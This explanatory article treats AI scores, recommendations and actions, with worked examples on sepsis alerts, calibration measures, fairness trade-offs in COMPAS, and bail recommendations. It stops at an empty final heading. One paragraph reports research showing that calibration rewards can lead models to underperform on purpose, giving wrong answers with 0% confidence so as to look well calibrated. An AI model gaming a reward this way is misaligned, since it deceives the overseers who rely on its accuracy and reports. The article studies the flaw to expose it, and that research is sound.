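# Scores, recommendations and actions: how safety requirements differ by what an AI system outputs

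## Scores, recommendations and actions defined

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can contribute to a decision by estimating how likely something is, advising a course of action, or carrying the action out. When a system only estimates or advises, a person still decides whether to act on its output. How much safer this makes it than a system that acts, if at all, depends on what the person does with the output and where the mistakes come from.

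Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to as many as half of the deaths in US hospitals, and early antibiotics improve survival, so many hospitals run software that monitors patients' records for signs of it. Suppose the software estimates a 20% chance that a patient has sepsis. Using the same data and estimate, it could show the doctor the number, advise the doctor to start antibiotics, or place the order itself so that the pharmacy begins to prepare the drug.

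The three outputs differ in how much still has to happen before anything changes for the patient. A score is a number or risk class that estimates how likely something is, without indicating what to do about it. A doctor who sees a score of 20% still has to judge whether that is high enough to treat, choose a treatment and order it. A recommendation names a course of action that a person can take or not, so the doctor only has to agree and place the order. An action changes something in the world when the system executes it, with no further human step. When the system places the order, a nurse still has to hang the drip and may notice a problem, but the order is already in force and someone has to intervene to stop it.

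### What each output adds

A score is a factual claim that later events can show to be right or wrong, at least over many patients. But the claim can be ambiguous. Cen, Siderius and colleagues, in *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, list five things that a 20 percent chance of rain could mean. For instance, it could mean that it will rain for a fifth of the day, or that two in ten forecasters expect rain. It could also mean that rain would fall on 20 out of 100 days with the same weather conditions. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, relies on this last meaning. If a sepsis score is calibrated, about 20% of the patients who receive a score of 20% turn out to have sepsis. Cen and colleagues point out that the outputs of many neural networks are called probabilities only because they fall between 0 and 1.

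Calibration alone does not make a score useful. If 3% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, giving every patient a score of 3% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a doctor decide whom to examine. A useful score also needs discrimination, which is how well it separates the cases that turn out positive from those that do not. Researchers usually measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would achieve 0.5 on this measure, and perfect separation would achieve 1.

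A recommendation adds a value judgment about how bad each possible error would be. Needless antibiotics can cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria, while a missed case can kill. In the simplest calculation, a 20% chance supports the recommendation "start antibiotics" only if a missed case is more than four times as bad as a needless course, and the data cannot determine that ratio. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a study of bail judges, describes recommendations as a "normative mapping from predictions to actions".

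Under medical guidelines, the same estimate can lead to different advice. *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis* (Conlon, Seelye and colleagues, 2026) summarises the current international guidance. Under that guidance, a patient in whom sepsis is merely possible should get antibiotics within about an hour if they are in shock (their circulation is failing). If they are not in shock, doctors should first look quickly for other explanations, and give antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. The likelihood of infection may be the same in both patients, but waiting is more dangerous for the one in shock.

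Before software can act, someone must give it permission, here to write orders into the record. A mistaken order, unlike a mistaken recommendation, takes effect without anyone having to accept it first. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by choosing and executing actions. Agents built on language models, the programs that generate text, typically act through tool calls. These are structured commands that the model uses to operate other software, for example to send an email, delete a file or, in this case, enter a prescription.

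Hospitals have begun to use agents, so far mostly for low-stakes tasks. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026), a trade-press account, describes two US health systems whose agents automate administrative tasks. Researchers have tested an agent on higher-stakes clinical decisions. TU Dresden (2026) announced in June that MIRA, an agent working inside electronic health records, had diagnosed more accurately than the physicians it was compared with and had made safe treatment decisions. The test replayed real past cases in a protected environment, so MIRA's decisions did not affect the patients. The results are therefore evidence of the quality of MIRA's judgment, but much weaker evidence of what happens when such orders take effect on a ward.

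### Four stages of automation

Researchers who study how people work with machines made similar distinctions long before language models existed. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

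| Stage | In the sepsis case | Output | Left to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collecting vital signs and laboratory results | None yet | Interpreting, deciding, ordering |
| Analysing it | Estimating a 20% chance of sepsis | Score | Deciding, ordering |
| Selecting a decision | Advising antibiotics | Recommendation | Accepting or refusing, ordering |
| Carrying it out | Placing the order | Action | Nothing before the order takes effect |

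The model remains in use. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a review of software that checks patients' medication lists, sorts the work by these stages: collecting the list, spotting discrepancies and deciding how to resolve them. In this field, the step from the second row of the table to the third is called an increase in the "degree of automation". *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a set of experiments with a collision-avoidance aid for ships, uses the term this way, describing an aid that also advises what to do as having a higher degree of automation than one that only diagnoses the situation.

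The stages do not match the outputs exactly. An infusion pump carries out a doctor's decision and selects nothing, so its automation is high at the last stage and zero at the one before. An AI system that chooses its own actions usually performs the earlier stages too. Software that places an antibiotic order has in effect estimated a risk and applied a threshold, even if it never displays the estimate and nobody wrote the threshold down.

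### Where errors enter

Errors can enter at six points: the choice of what to predict, the estimate, the threshold, the person's response, the execution, and the effect on later data. Most of them can be seen in the Epic Sepsis Model, part of the health-record software of the US company Epic Systems. By August 2025, 731 hospitals belonged to organisations using its second version. The model recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model over 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems.

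The choice of what to predict can cause problems before a score is ever computed. No single test settles whether a patient has sepsis. The study used standard research criteria, which require signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection. An infection counts as suspected when clinicians have ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient who had sepsis but did not get both counts as not having it. The score is therefore judged partly on how well it predicts what clinicians noticed, and a score that better predicted the disease itself could appear less accurate.

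The estimate may then be poor or missing. Discrimination was respectable, ranging from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. But the developer advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude 9.8% to 30.1% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. Those patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model had produced a usable score. This failure occurs while information is being gathered, so better analysis would not fix it.

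A threshold is the score at or above which a given response is advised or taken. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set it at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A patient with a score of 20 would then trigger an alert in Michigan but not at Emory. A score of 20 does not necessarily mean a 20% chance of sepsis. Of the Emory patients whose score reached 37, only a quarter developed sepsis. At the thresholds that would catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at the four sites did not have sepsis. A separate evaluation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar result at a threshold of 25, where 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis. When each score was counted separately, instead of each patient, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

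Staff who meet that many false alarms may stop looking, so their response becomes another source of error. That response matters a good deal when the alert is correct. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, reports on a different warning system, TREWS, in five hospitals. Where clinicians confirmed its alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment for differences between patients. The quick responses were not assigned at random, so some of the gap may reflect which patients get one. The direction is still what one would expect, since an accurate warning can't help a patient if everyone ignores it.

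Execution can fail even after a sound decision. Conlon and colleagues examined 6,705 patients who came to Michigan hospitals with presumed bacterial sepsis and low blood pressure, and found that 65.8% received antibiotics within three hours of arrival. The figure reflects both slow recognition and slow delivery. Software that placed the order itself might well reduce some of the delay, but it might also order the wrong dose, or order for the wrong patient, before anyone had checked the order.

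Finally, a model's output can alter the data people later use to evaluate it. Wong and colleagues measured the model's performance while clinicians were already receiving its alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the criteria for a sepsis case, so a false alarm can help cause the patient to be counted as one. Although the study could not rule out this effect, it gives reasons to think it was modest: sepsis rates stayed close to their historical level, and all four systems had already used alerts from the older version.

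Moving from a score to an action removes only one of these six points, the person's response. A doctor can then no longer catch a bad estimate or overlook a good one. The points before it stay the same. If a hospital limits its software to scores, its staff take over the threshold and the execution, and each of them will apply their own cut-off, perhaps without noticing.

### Where the boundaries blur

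In practice, these categories are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Few doctors would see an 85% chance of sepsis and feel free to do nothing, so a high enough score works as advice whether or not anyone intended it. An alert is even closer to advice, because someone has already chosen the score that triggers it. A designer can also hide advice inside a score, which is harder to spot. Cen and colleagues imagine a treatment tool that has learned that a certain doctor tends to avoid surgery, so it reports a risk of 0.9 when its own estimate is 0.7. The doctor sees what looks like a statement of fact, but the number is a recommendation that contains a hidden value judgment.

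Ranked lists hide a threshold in another way. If the software sorts a ward's patients by sepsis risk and a nurse has time to examine only five, the cut-off falls between the fifth and sixth patients. Nobody has weighed the harm of missing the sixth, and the cut-off moves on a day with two nurses.

A drafted order falls between a recommendation and an action. HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026) describes a system that listens to a consultation and drafts orders for prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals as the doctor talks. A draft that the doctor reads and corrects is a recommendation. If the doctor signs forty drafts at the end of a shift without reading them, the software is in effect prescribing, although its design has not changed. Advice that people always follow works like an action, and the European Union's Court of Justice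 reasoned similarly about credit scores in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling.

The same system can also recommend in some cases and act in others. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, a law article on European data-protection rules, distinguishes "assisting" medical AI, whose suggestions a professional may accept or reject, from partly automated systems that make the medical decision and request human input only in certain instances. In the remaining instances, no one receives a recommendation.

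The design documents are therefore not enough to classify a system's output. One must also know how often people depart from it and whether they have the time and information to do so. Even the people involved may not know what role the output plays. In the *ROECSG report*, a survey of AI use in radiation oncology, 16 of 68 users said that AI informed their management of patients, 3 said that it drove clinical decisions, and 8 were unsure what part it played.

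## Scores: what calibration guarantees and what it leaves out

Calibration is the usual standard for a score that people read as a probability. Write S for the score and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if a patient turns out to have sepsis and Y = 0 if not. The score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value s that it takes,

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

The match has to hold at 5% and 60% as well as at 20%. The condition applies to groups of patients who share a score and does not determine a true probability for any one of them. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note that one calibrated forecaster can put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and another at 30% without contradiction, because each number is an average over a different set of days.

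### Measuring calibration

No real score meets the condition exactly, so researchers measure how far it falls short. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average of (s − y)² over all cases. A patient with a score of 20% adds 0.64 to the total if they have sepsis and 0.04 if they do not. Lower values are better. If the true chance is p, a forecast of s has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + (s − p)², which is smallest when s equals p. A forecaster therefore does best by reporting what they believe, and statisticians call any measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

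Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. The analyst sorts cases into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a blood test splits the patients into two groups of 500, one with 10 cases and the other with 90. The table compares three scores a hospital might use. For discrimination, a tie between a patient with sepsis and one without counts as half.

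| Score | What patients receive | Brier score | ECE | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10% for everyone | 0.090 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Split | 2% for one half, 18% for the other | 0.084 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Inflated | 2% for one half, 40% for the other | 0.108 | 0.11 | 0.72 |

The flat and split scores are both perfectly calibrated, but only the split score helps a doctor choose whom to treat. The inflated score ranks patients as well as the split score but gives half of them a badly wrong number. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to distinguish between patients, but it combines the two faults into one number. The flat score gets a better Brier score than the inflated one, even though it contains no information about individual patients.

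ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on the half of days when it stays dry and a 49.99% chance on the half when it rains. With five equal-width bins, both forecasts fall in the bin from 40% to 60%, where the average forecast matches the frequency of rain, so ECE is zero. With ten bins, the boundary at 50% separates the two forecasts, and ECE is about 50%.

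### What a calibrated score guarantees

Calibration lets a user act on the score as if it were the true probability. Suppose a doctor counts a missed case of sepsis as 0.9 units of harm and a needless course of antibiotics as 0.1. Treating a patient then does less expected harm than not treating when the chance of sepsis is above 10%. With the split score, the doctor treats the half of patients at 18% and doesn't treat the half at 2%. The expected harm is 50 units, 41 from needless treatment and 9 from missed cases. Because the score is calibrated, the actual harm is also 50. With the flat score, the doctor can only treat everyone or no one, and the harm is 90 either way.

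*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls the two guarantees "no surprises" and "no regrets". No surprises means that the expected loss a user calculates from the scores equals the average loss they suffer. No regrets means that no other rule based on the score alone would have done better. Both hold whatever the user's loss function is. This lets a developer separate the estimate from the value judgment and supply a calibrated score without knowing how bad each hospital considers a missed case.

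With the inflated score, both guarantees fail. The same doctor still treats the right half of the patients, but expects 39 units of harm and gets 50. A second doctor, who worries more about needless antibiotics, counts a missed case as 0.7 and a needless course as 0.3, and so treats patients who score 30% or higher. This doctor sees a score of 40% for half the ward, treats those patients and causes 130 units of harm, compared with 70 if no one had been treated.

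Even perfect calibration has limits. "No regrets" applies only to rules based on the score alone, so a doctor who also examines the patient may do better by departing from the score. The guarantee also holds only on average across everyone. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease score that is calibrated for the general population but wrong for patients with a particular medical history, who are too few to affect the overall figures. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires the score to be calibrated within each of a large collection of subgroups, but someone has to choose the subgroups. Finally, the guarantee assumes that the predictions don't change the outcomes.

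### Accuracy where it affects a choice

The inflated score led one doctor to the right treatments and the other to the wrong ones. This suggests requiring calibration only to the extent that it affects people's decisions. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines such a requirement for a set of users, each with possible actions and a loss for every combination of action and outcome. A predictor is decision-calibrated for them if, for each user's losses and each decision rule in the set, the average loss calculated from the predicted probabilities equals the actual average loss. The inflated score fails this test even for the first doctor, who chose the right treatments but expected too little harm.

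The weaker standard matters most when there are many possible outcomes. A skin-lesion classifier spreads its probability over a list of diagnoses. Full calibration would require checking every combination of probabilities it might give, and the data needed for that grows exponentially with the number of diagnoses. But a doctor usually chooses among a handful of treatments. Zhao and colleagues designed a correction procedure whose data requirement grows much more slowly, as a polynomial in the number of diagnoses and actions. On a skin-lesion dataset and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the procedure led to better decisions than existing recalibration methods.

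They also showed that a common shortcut guarantees little. Many developers check only the probability of the top answer, for example whether the model's first choice is right 80% of the time when the model is 80% confident in it. This "confidence calibration" is enough for a user who will either accept the top answer or say "I don't know", but it offers no general guarantee to a doctor whose treatment depends on how likely the second diagnosis is. Most calibration tests of language models measure this limited kind.

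A related measure, calibration decision loss, is the most that any user could gain by translating each score into a different number before acting on it, in the worst case over all decisions with bounded stakes. This loss can be large even when the numerical error is tiny, as the rain forecaster shows. Its forecasts are within 0.01 percentage points of a calibrated forecast that always gives 50%, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance exceeds 50% will carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one. Hartline and colleagues explain that this happens because choices change abruptly at a threshold, while forecasts vary smoothly.

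No finite sample is enough to estimate calibration decision loss in general, because a score can take infinitely many values and the sample may contain only one case at each. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the problem becomes manageable if users may apply only simple translations, such as those that never reverse the order of two scores. Several standard recalibration methods already search among translations of this kind.

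In practice, a user often knows only that a score is partly calibrated. A hospital might have checked only that the average score matches the overall rate of sepsis. A score that gave half the patients 1% and the other half 19% would pass that check even if the sepsis rate was 10% in both halves. Acting on a partly calibrated score as if it were the true risk is no longer guaranteed to be the best policy.

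Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, worked out how a cautious user should act when a score is only partially calibrated. The user should consider every pattern of true frequencies consistent with what is known about the score, and pick the rule with the best worst-case result. If nothing is known, that means ignoring the score and taking the safest action. If the score is fully calibrated, it means acting on the score directly. Decision calibration for that user is a weaker condition than full calibration, but it is enough to make acting directly the best cautious rule. In tests on two datasets, a cautious rule did better than acting on the raw forecast when conditions shifted in ways that preserved the partial guarantee, and almost as well otherwise.

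### Calibrated for the wrong target

All of these measures take the recorded outcome, Y, as given. If Y is not what the user cares about, a score can pass them all and still mislead. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found such a case in a commercial product that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its care programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

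The algorithm predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. With the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, which the researchers attribute to barriers to getting care and to differences in how the health system treats them. The score therefore understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients, even though it predicted costs accurately. When the researchers simulated a selection in which equally sick patients had an equal chance, the Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

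The researchers found this because they could also compare the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. No calibration check against costs would have revealed it. They then trained new models on the same data with different targets. The share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions that flared up. The choice of target greatly changed who would get help, although each model predicted the other's target reasonably well.

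Doctors made the final decision for most patients in this system, and they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with the same score would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors saw contextual information from the patients' records, but the score had already determined which patients they were asked to consider.

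Courts face a similar problem because they want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the data record only whether the police caught them. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites federal statistics showing that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people recorded as not reoffending may therefore have reoffended. Suppose 40% of released defendants reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, but police catch half of the reoffenders in the first and a quarter in the second. A score calibrated to arrests would average 20% in the first neighbourhood and 10% in the second, and checking it against arrest records would not reveal that the reoffending rates are equal.

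### Two groups with different base rates

Even with the right target, a calibrated score's errors can be very uneven between groups. The best-known dispute about this is over COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica analysed its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. They found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high risk, and that among those who did, White defendants were more often rated low risk. Northpointe replied that about the same proportion of Black and White defendants rated high risk went on to reoffend. Other researchers showed that the scores were calibrated for both groups.

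Both sides' numbers were correct. An invented example shows how this can happen. A score takes only two values, 60% and 20%, and is perfectly calibrated in each of two groups of 1,000 people. A court treats a score of 60% as high risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Score of 60% | 750, of whom 450 reoffend | 250, of whom 150 reoffend |
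| Score of 20% | 250, of whom 50 reoffend | 750, of whom 150 reoffend |
| False positive rate: rated high risk among those who do not reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| False negative rate: rated low risk among those who reoffend | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

Among people who do not reoffend, those in Group A are four times as likely to be rated high risk as those in Group B. Nobody's score depends on their group. The gap arises because more people in Group A have a score of 60%, and 40% of the people with that score do not reoffend.

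Chouldechova showed that this follows from an equation that holds for any instrument with a high-risk cut-off:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. If PPV is the same in two groups and p differs, FPR and FNR cannot both be the same. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants had a recorded new offence within two years. If PPV and FNR were the same for both groups, the FPR for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the FPR for White defendants.

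*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a version that needs no cut-off. Three conditions can all hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect: the score is calibrated within each group, the average score of people who reoffend is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of people who do not.

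In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, p. If those who reoffend have an average score of a and those who do not have an average score of b, then pa + (1 − p)b = p. Unless a is 1 and b is 0, this rearranges to b / (1 − a) = p / (1 − p). The same a and b cannot satisfy that equation for two different base rates, so groups with different base rates can share the same a and b only if prediction is perfect. Meeting the conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The proof applies to any method of assigning scores, so replacing the software with a person does not avoid the problem.

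At least one of PPV, the false positive rate and the false negative rate has to differ between the groups, and calibration theory cannot determine which. Chouldechova considers keeping PPV and the false positive rates equal and letting the false negative rates differ. The instrument would then miss around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. Allowing PPV to differ would equalize both error rates, and she thinks this may be preferable in some cases, but the same rating would then imply a different chance of reoffending depending on the defendant's group.

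The theorem does not determine how much of a particular disparity is unavoidable or acceptable. In a separate analysis of people who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones, and still 1.72 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. The base rates are calculated from recorded offences, so unequal policing could also account for part of the difference between them.

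How much the imbalance matters, and so whether the score is fair, depends on how the score is used. If a high rating brings a longer sentence, errors harm the people wrongly rated high risk. Under a simple policy with one sentence for high risk and a shorter one for low risk, the gap in average sentence length between the groups' non-reoffenders is the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high rating brings extra support instead, as with an instrument that US federal courts use to plan supervision after conviction, the same errors may benefit the people they affect.

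### How well calibrated language models are

A language model can give a score for almost any question, including how likely its own answer is to be right. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and state their confidence in each answer. Some questions required careful calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

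Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test, came last with 0.367. Its stated confidence was nearly always either close to 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions.

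The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these rankings don't reflect calibration alone. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was underconfident in all four categories. One volunteer is also a weak basis for comparing models with people. Still, users should not act on the stated confidence of a model that does worse than an honest guesser.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models on judging whether a text is faithful to its source, and found that the verdicts of post-2025 models were more consistent with their stated confidence than those of earlier models. This result holds for the study's own prompts, which define each confidence level and improved calibration in both generations.

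### What reinforcement learning does to stated confidence

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, the model has no incentive to state its confidence honestly. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematical benchmarks and eight of general reasoning and knowledge.

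| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | ECE, general | Discrimination, maths | Discrimination, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 59.3% | 34.4% | 46.9% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Reward for correctness only | 64.2% | 31.5% | 51.5% | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 65.3% | 14.5% | 31.2% | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| The same, after fine-tuning on varied confidence levels | 67.2% | 8.6% | 18.2% | 0.86 | 0.71 |

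Training for correctness alone made the model more accurate at mathematics but left its calibration poor, and slightly worse on general questions. On the general questions, it was right 43.9% of the time with a calibration error of 51.5%, which implies an average stated confidence of around 95% if nearly all of the error was overconfidence. Adding a Brier-score penalty to the reward more than halved the calibration error in mathematics without reducing accuracy. The improvement carried over only partly to general questions, so good calibration on one kind of task is weak evidence of good calibration on another.

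One obstacle is that models initially state only a few confidence levels, all of them high. In samples from Qwen3-8B and two other open models, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and wrong answers had high confidence too. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model produces, and Wang and colleagues prove that the less likely a model is to state a given confidence level, the more weakly training pushes it towards or away from that level. They address this by fine-tuning the model on examples that cover the whole range before reinforcement learning (last row of the table).

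A reward for calibration can also encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose a correct answer with confidence c earns 1 − k(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −kc², where k sets the weight on calibration. With k = 2, a model that has a 25% chance of solving a problem, and honestly states 25%, earns −0.125 on average. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence, it earns 0. With k = 1, the honest attempt earns 0.0625 on average, so it is the better choice. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards have this flaw and shows that models can learn to exploit it on practical datasets. A model trained with such a reward could look well calibrated because it deliberately answers hard questions wrongly and states 0% confidence.

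What a model's confidence should measure also depends on when the model states it. Before reasoning, it should be the probability that the model will solve a problem of this kind, and afterwards, the probability that its particular answer is right. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to give both numbers, using the success rate over repeated attempts as the target before reasoning and the correctness of the actual answer as the target afterwards. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this cut ECE on a mathematics dataset by 52.5% compared with the best method that asked for only one number, while accuracy stayed within 2.1 percentage points of the best. The first number could help a user decide whether to give the model the task, and the second whether to rely on the result. None of these studies tested whether a model acts in line with the confidence it states.

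### Whether the probabilities fit together

Calibration compares probabilities with outcomes. Probabilities should also agree with each other. If a news source may be either careful or careless, the law of total probability requires that

P(claim true) = P(careful) × P(true | careful) + P(careless) × P(true | careless).

Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance that a source is careful. It also estimates that the source's claim has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and a 50% chance if the source is careless. The claim should then have a 78% chance of being true. If the model gives 70% when asked directly whether the claim is true, its answer depends on how the user breaks up the question.

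*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on problems of this form. Each model received records, such as a source's past reports or an inspection log, and answered each part of the question in a separate conversation so that it could not see its other answers. Potash compared the model's direct answer with the one computed from the parts and measured the gap in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, which is less than 2 percentage points for each. It was 0.15 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, 0.21 for Grok 4.7, 0.26 for both Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

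The models did well when the problem stated every number and they only had to calculate. The gaps grew when the evidence was verbal and a claim depended on several linked facts, reaching 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Problems of this second kind are closer to those on which people would want a model's judgment.

Some of the inconsistency is noise from the wording of the question. Potash asked some questions in three different ways and found that this noise explained most of GLM 5.3's gap, so averaging several answers would help. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but much of it persisted however the question was worded. Models that reasoned longer were not more consistent. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per answer, and Grok 4.7 used about 7,200.

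A small gap does not show that a score is calibrated, because consistent probabilities can still all be wrong. A large gap is a useful warning, because in every model the answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Unlike calibration error, the gap can be computed before the outcome is known, so a user could check it before relying on the score.

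## Recommendations: how a threshold turns a score into advice, and what judges do with it

A score becomes a recommendation once someone fixes a threshold, and where the threshold belongs depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Write p for the probability that a patient has sepsis, c_FP for the cost of a needless intervention (a false positive) and c_FN for the cost of a missed case (a false negative). Treatment is a mistake only if the patient does not have sepsis, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Withholding treatment is a mistake only if the patient does have it, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Treatment is at least as good when (1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN, which rearranges to

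p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a hospital considers a missed case nine times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics, the threshold is the 10% used earlier, and the software should advise treatment for a patient with a 20% chance of sepsis. If the hospital considers a missed case only three times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%, and the software should advise against treating the same patient, even though the score is still 20%. A doctor who sees only the advice cannot tell how much of it comes from the patient's condition and how much from the hospital's view of the two errors.

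The formula can also be used in reverse: a threshold of t implies that a missed case is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a needless intervention. A hospital that advises treatment at 5% is acting as if a missed case were 19 times as bad, even if nobody there has discussed the ratio. This assumes that the score is calibrated and that the harm from each type of error is the same for every patient. The sepsis guidelines drop the second assumption by recommending earlier treatment for patients in shock.

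### Who sets the threshold

The best field evidence on recommendations comes from US courts. After an arrest, a judge decides the terms on which the defendant can go home to await trial. The judge may require money bail, a sum the defendant must deposit to be released. Many courts give the judge the result of a risk-assessment instrument, which is a standard procedure, often a points table, for scoring a person's risk.

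More than 40 counties use one called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It computes three scores from nine factors covering the defendant's age and criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. Two of the scores have six levels each and estimate the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. The third is a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.

A separate formula, the Decision-Making Framework, turns the three scores into a recommendation for the judge. According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), it combines them with other information, such as the jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour. Two counties could therefore make opposite recommendations for a defendant with the same scores.

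Kentucky's legislature set its threshold by law. In June 2011 a new law began to recommend release without money bail for every defendant rated low or moderate risk. The state's own instrument added up points for yes-or-no answers about the defendant's record, the charge and personal circumstances such as a verified address. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

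Albright points out that nothing in the scoring required a cut-off of 14. About 90% of cases fell below it, yet judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. To match what judges were already doing, the state would have had to set the cut-off at 4. The legislature was responding to a growing number of people behind bars, and by choosing 14 it asked judges to be far more lenient than they had been.

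### What a recommendation adds to a score

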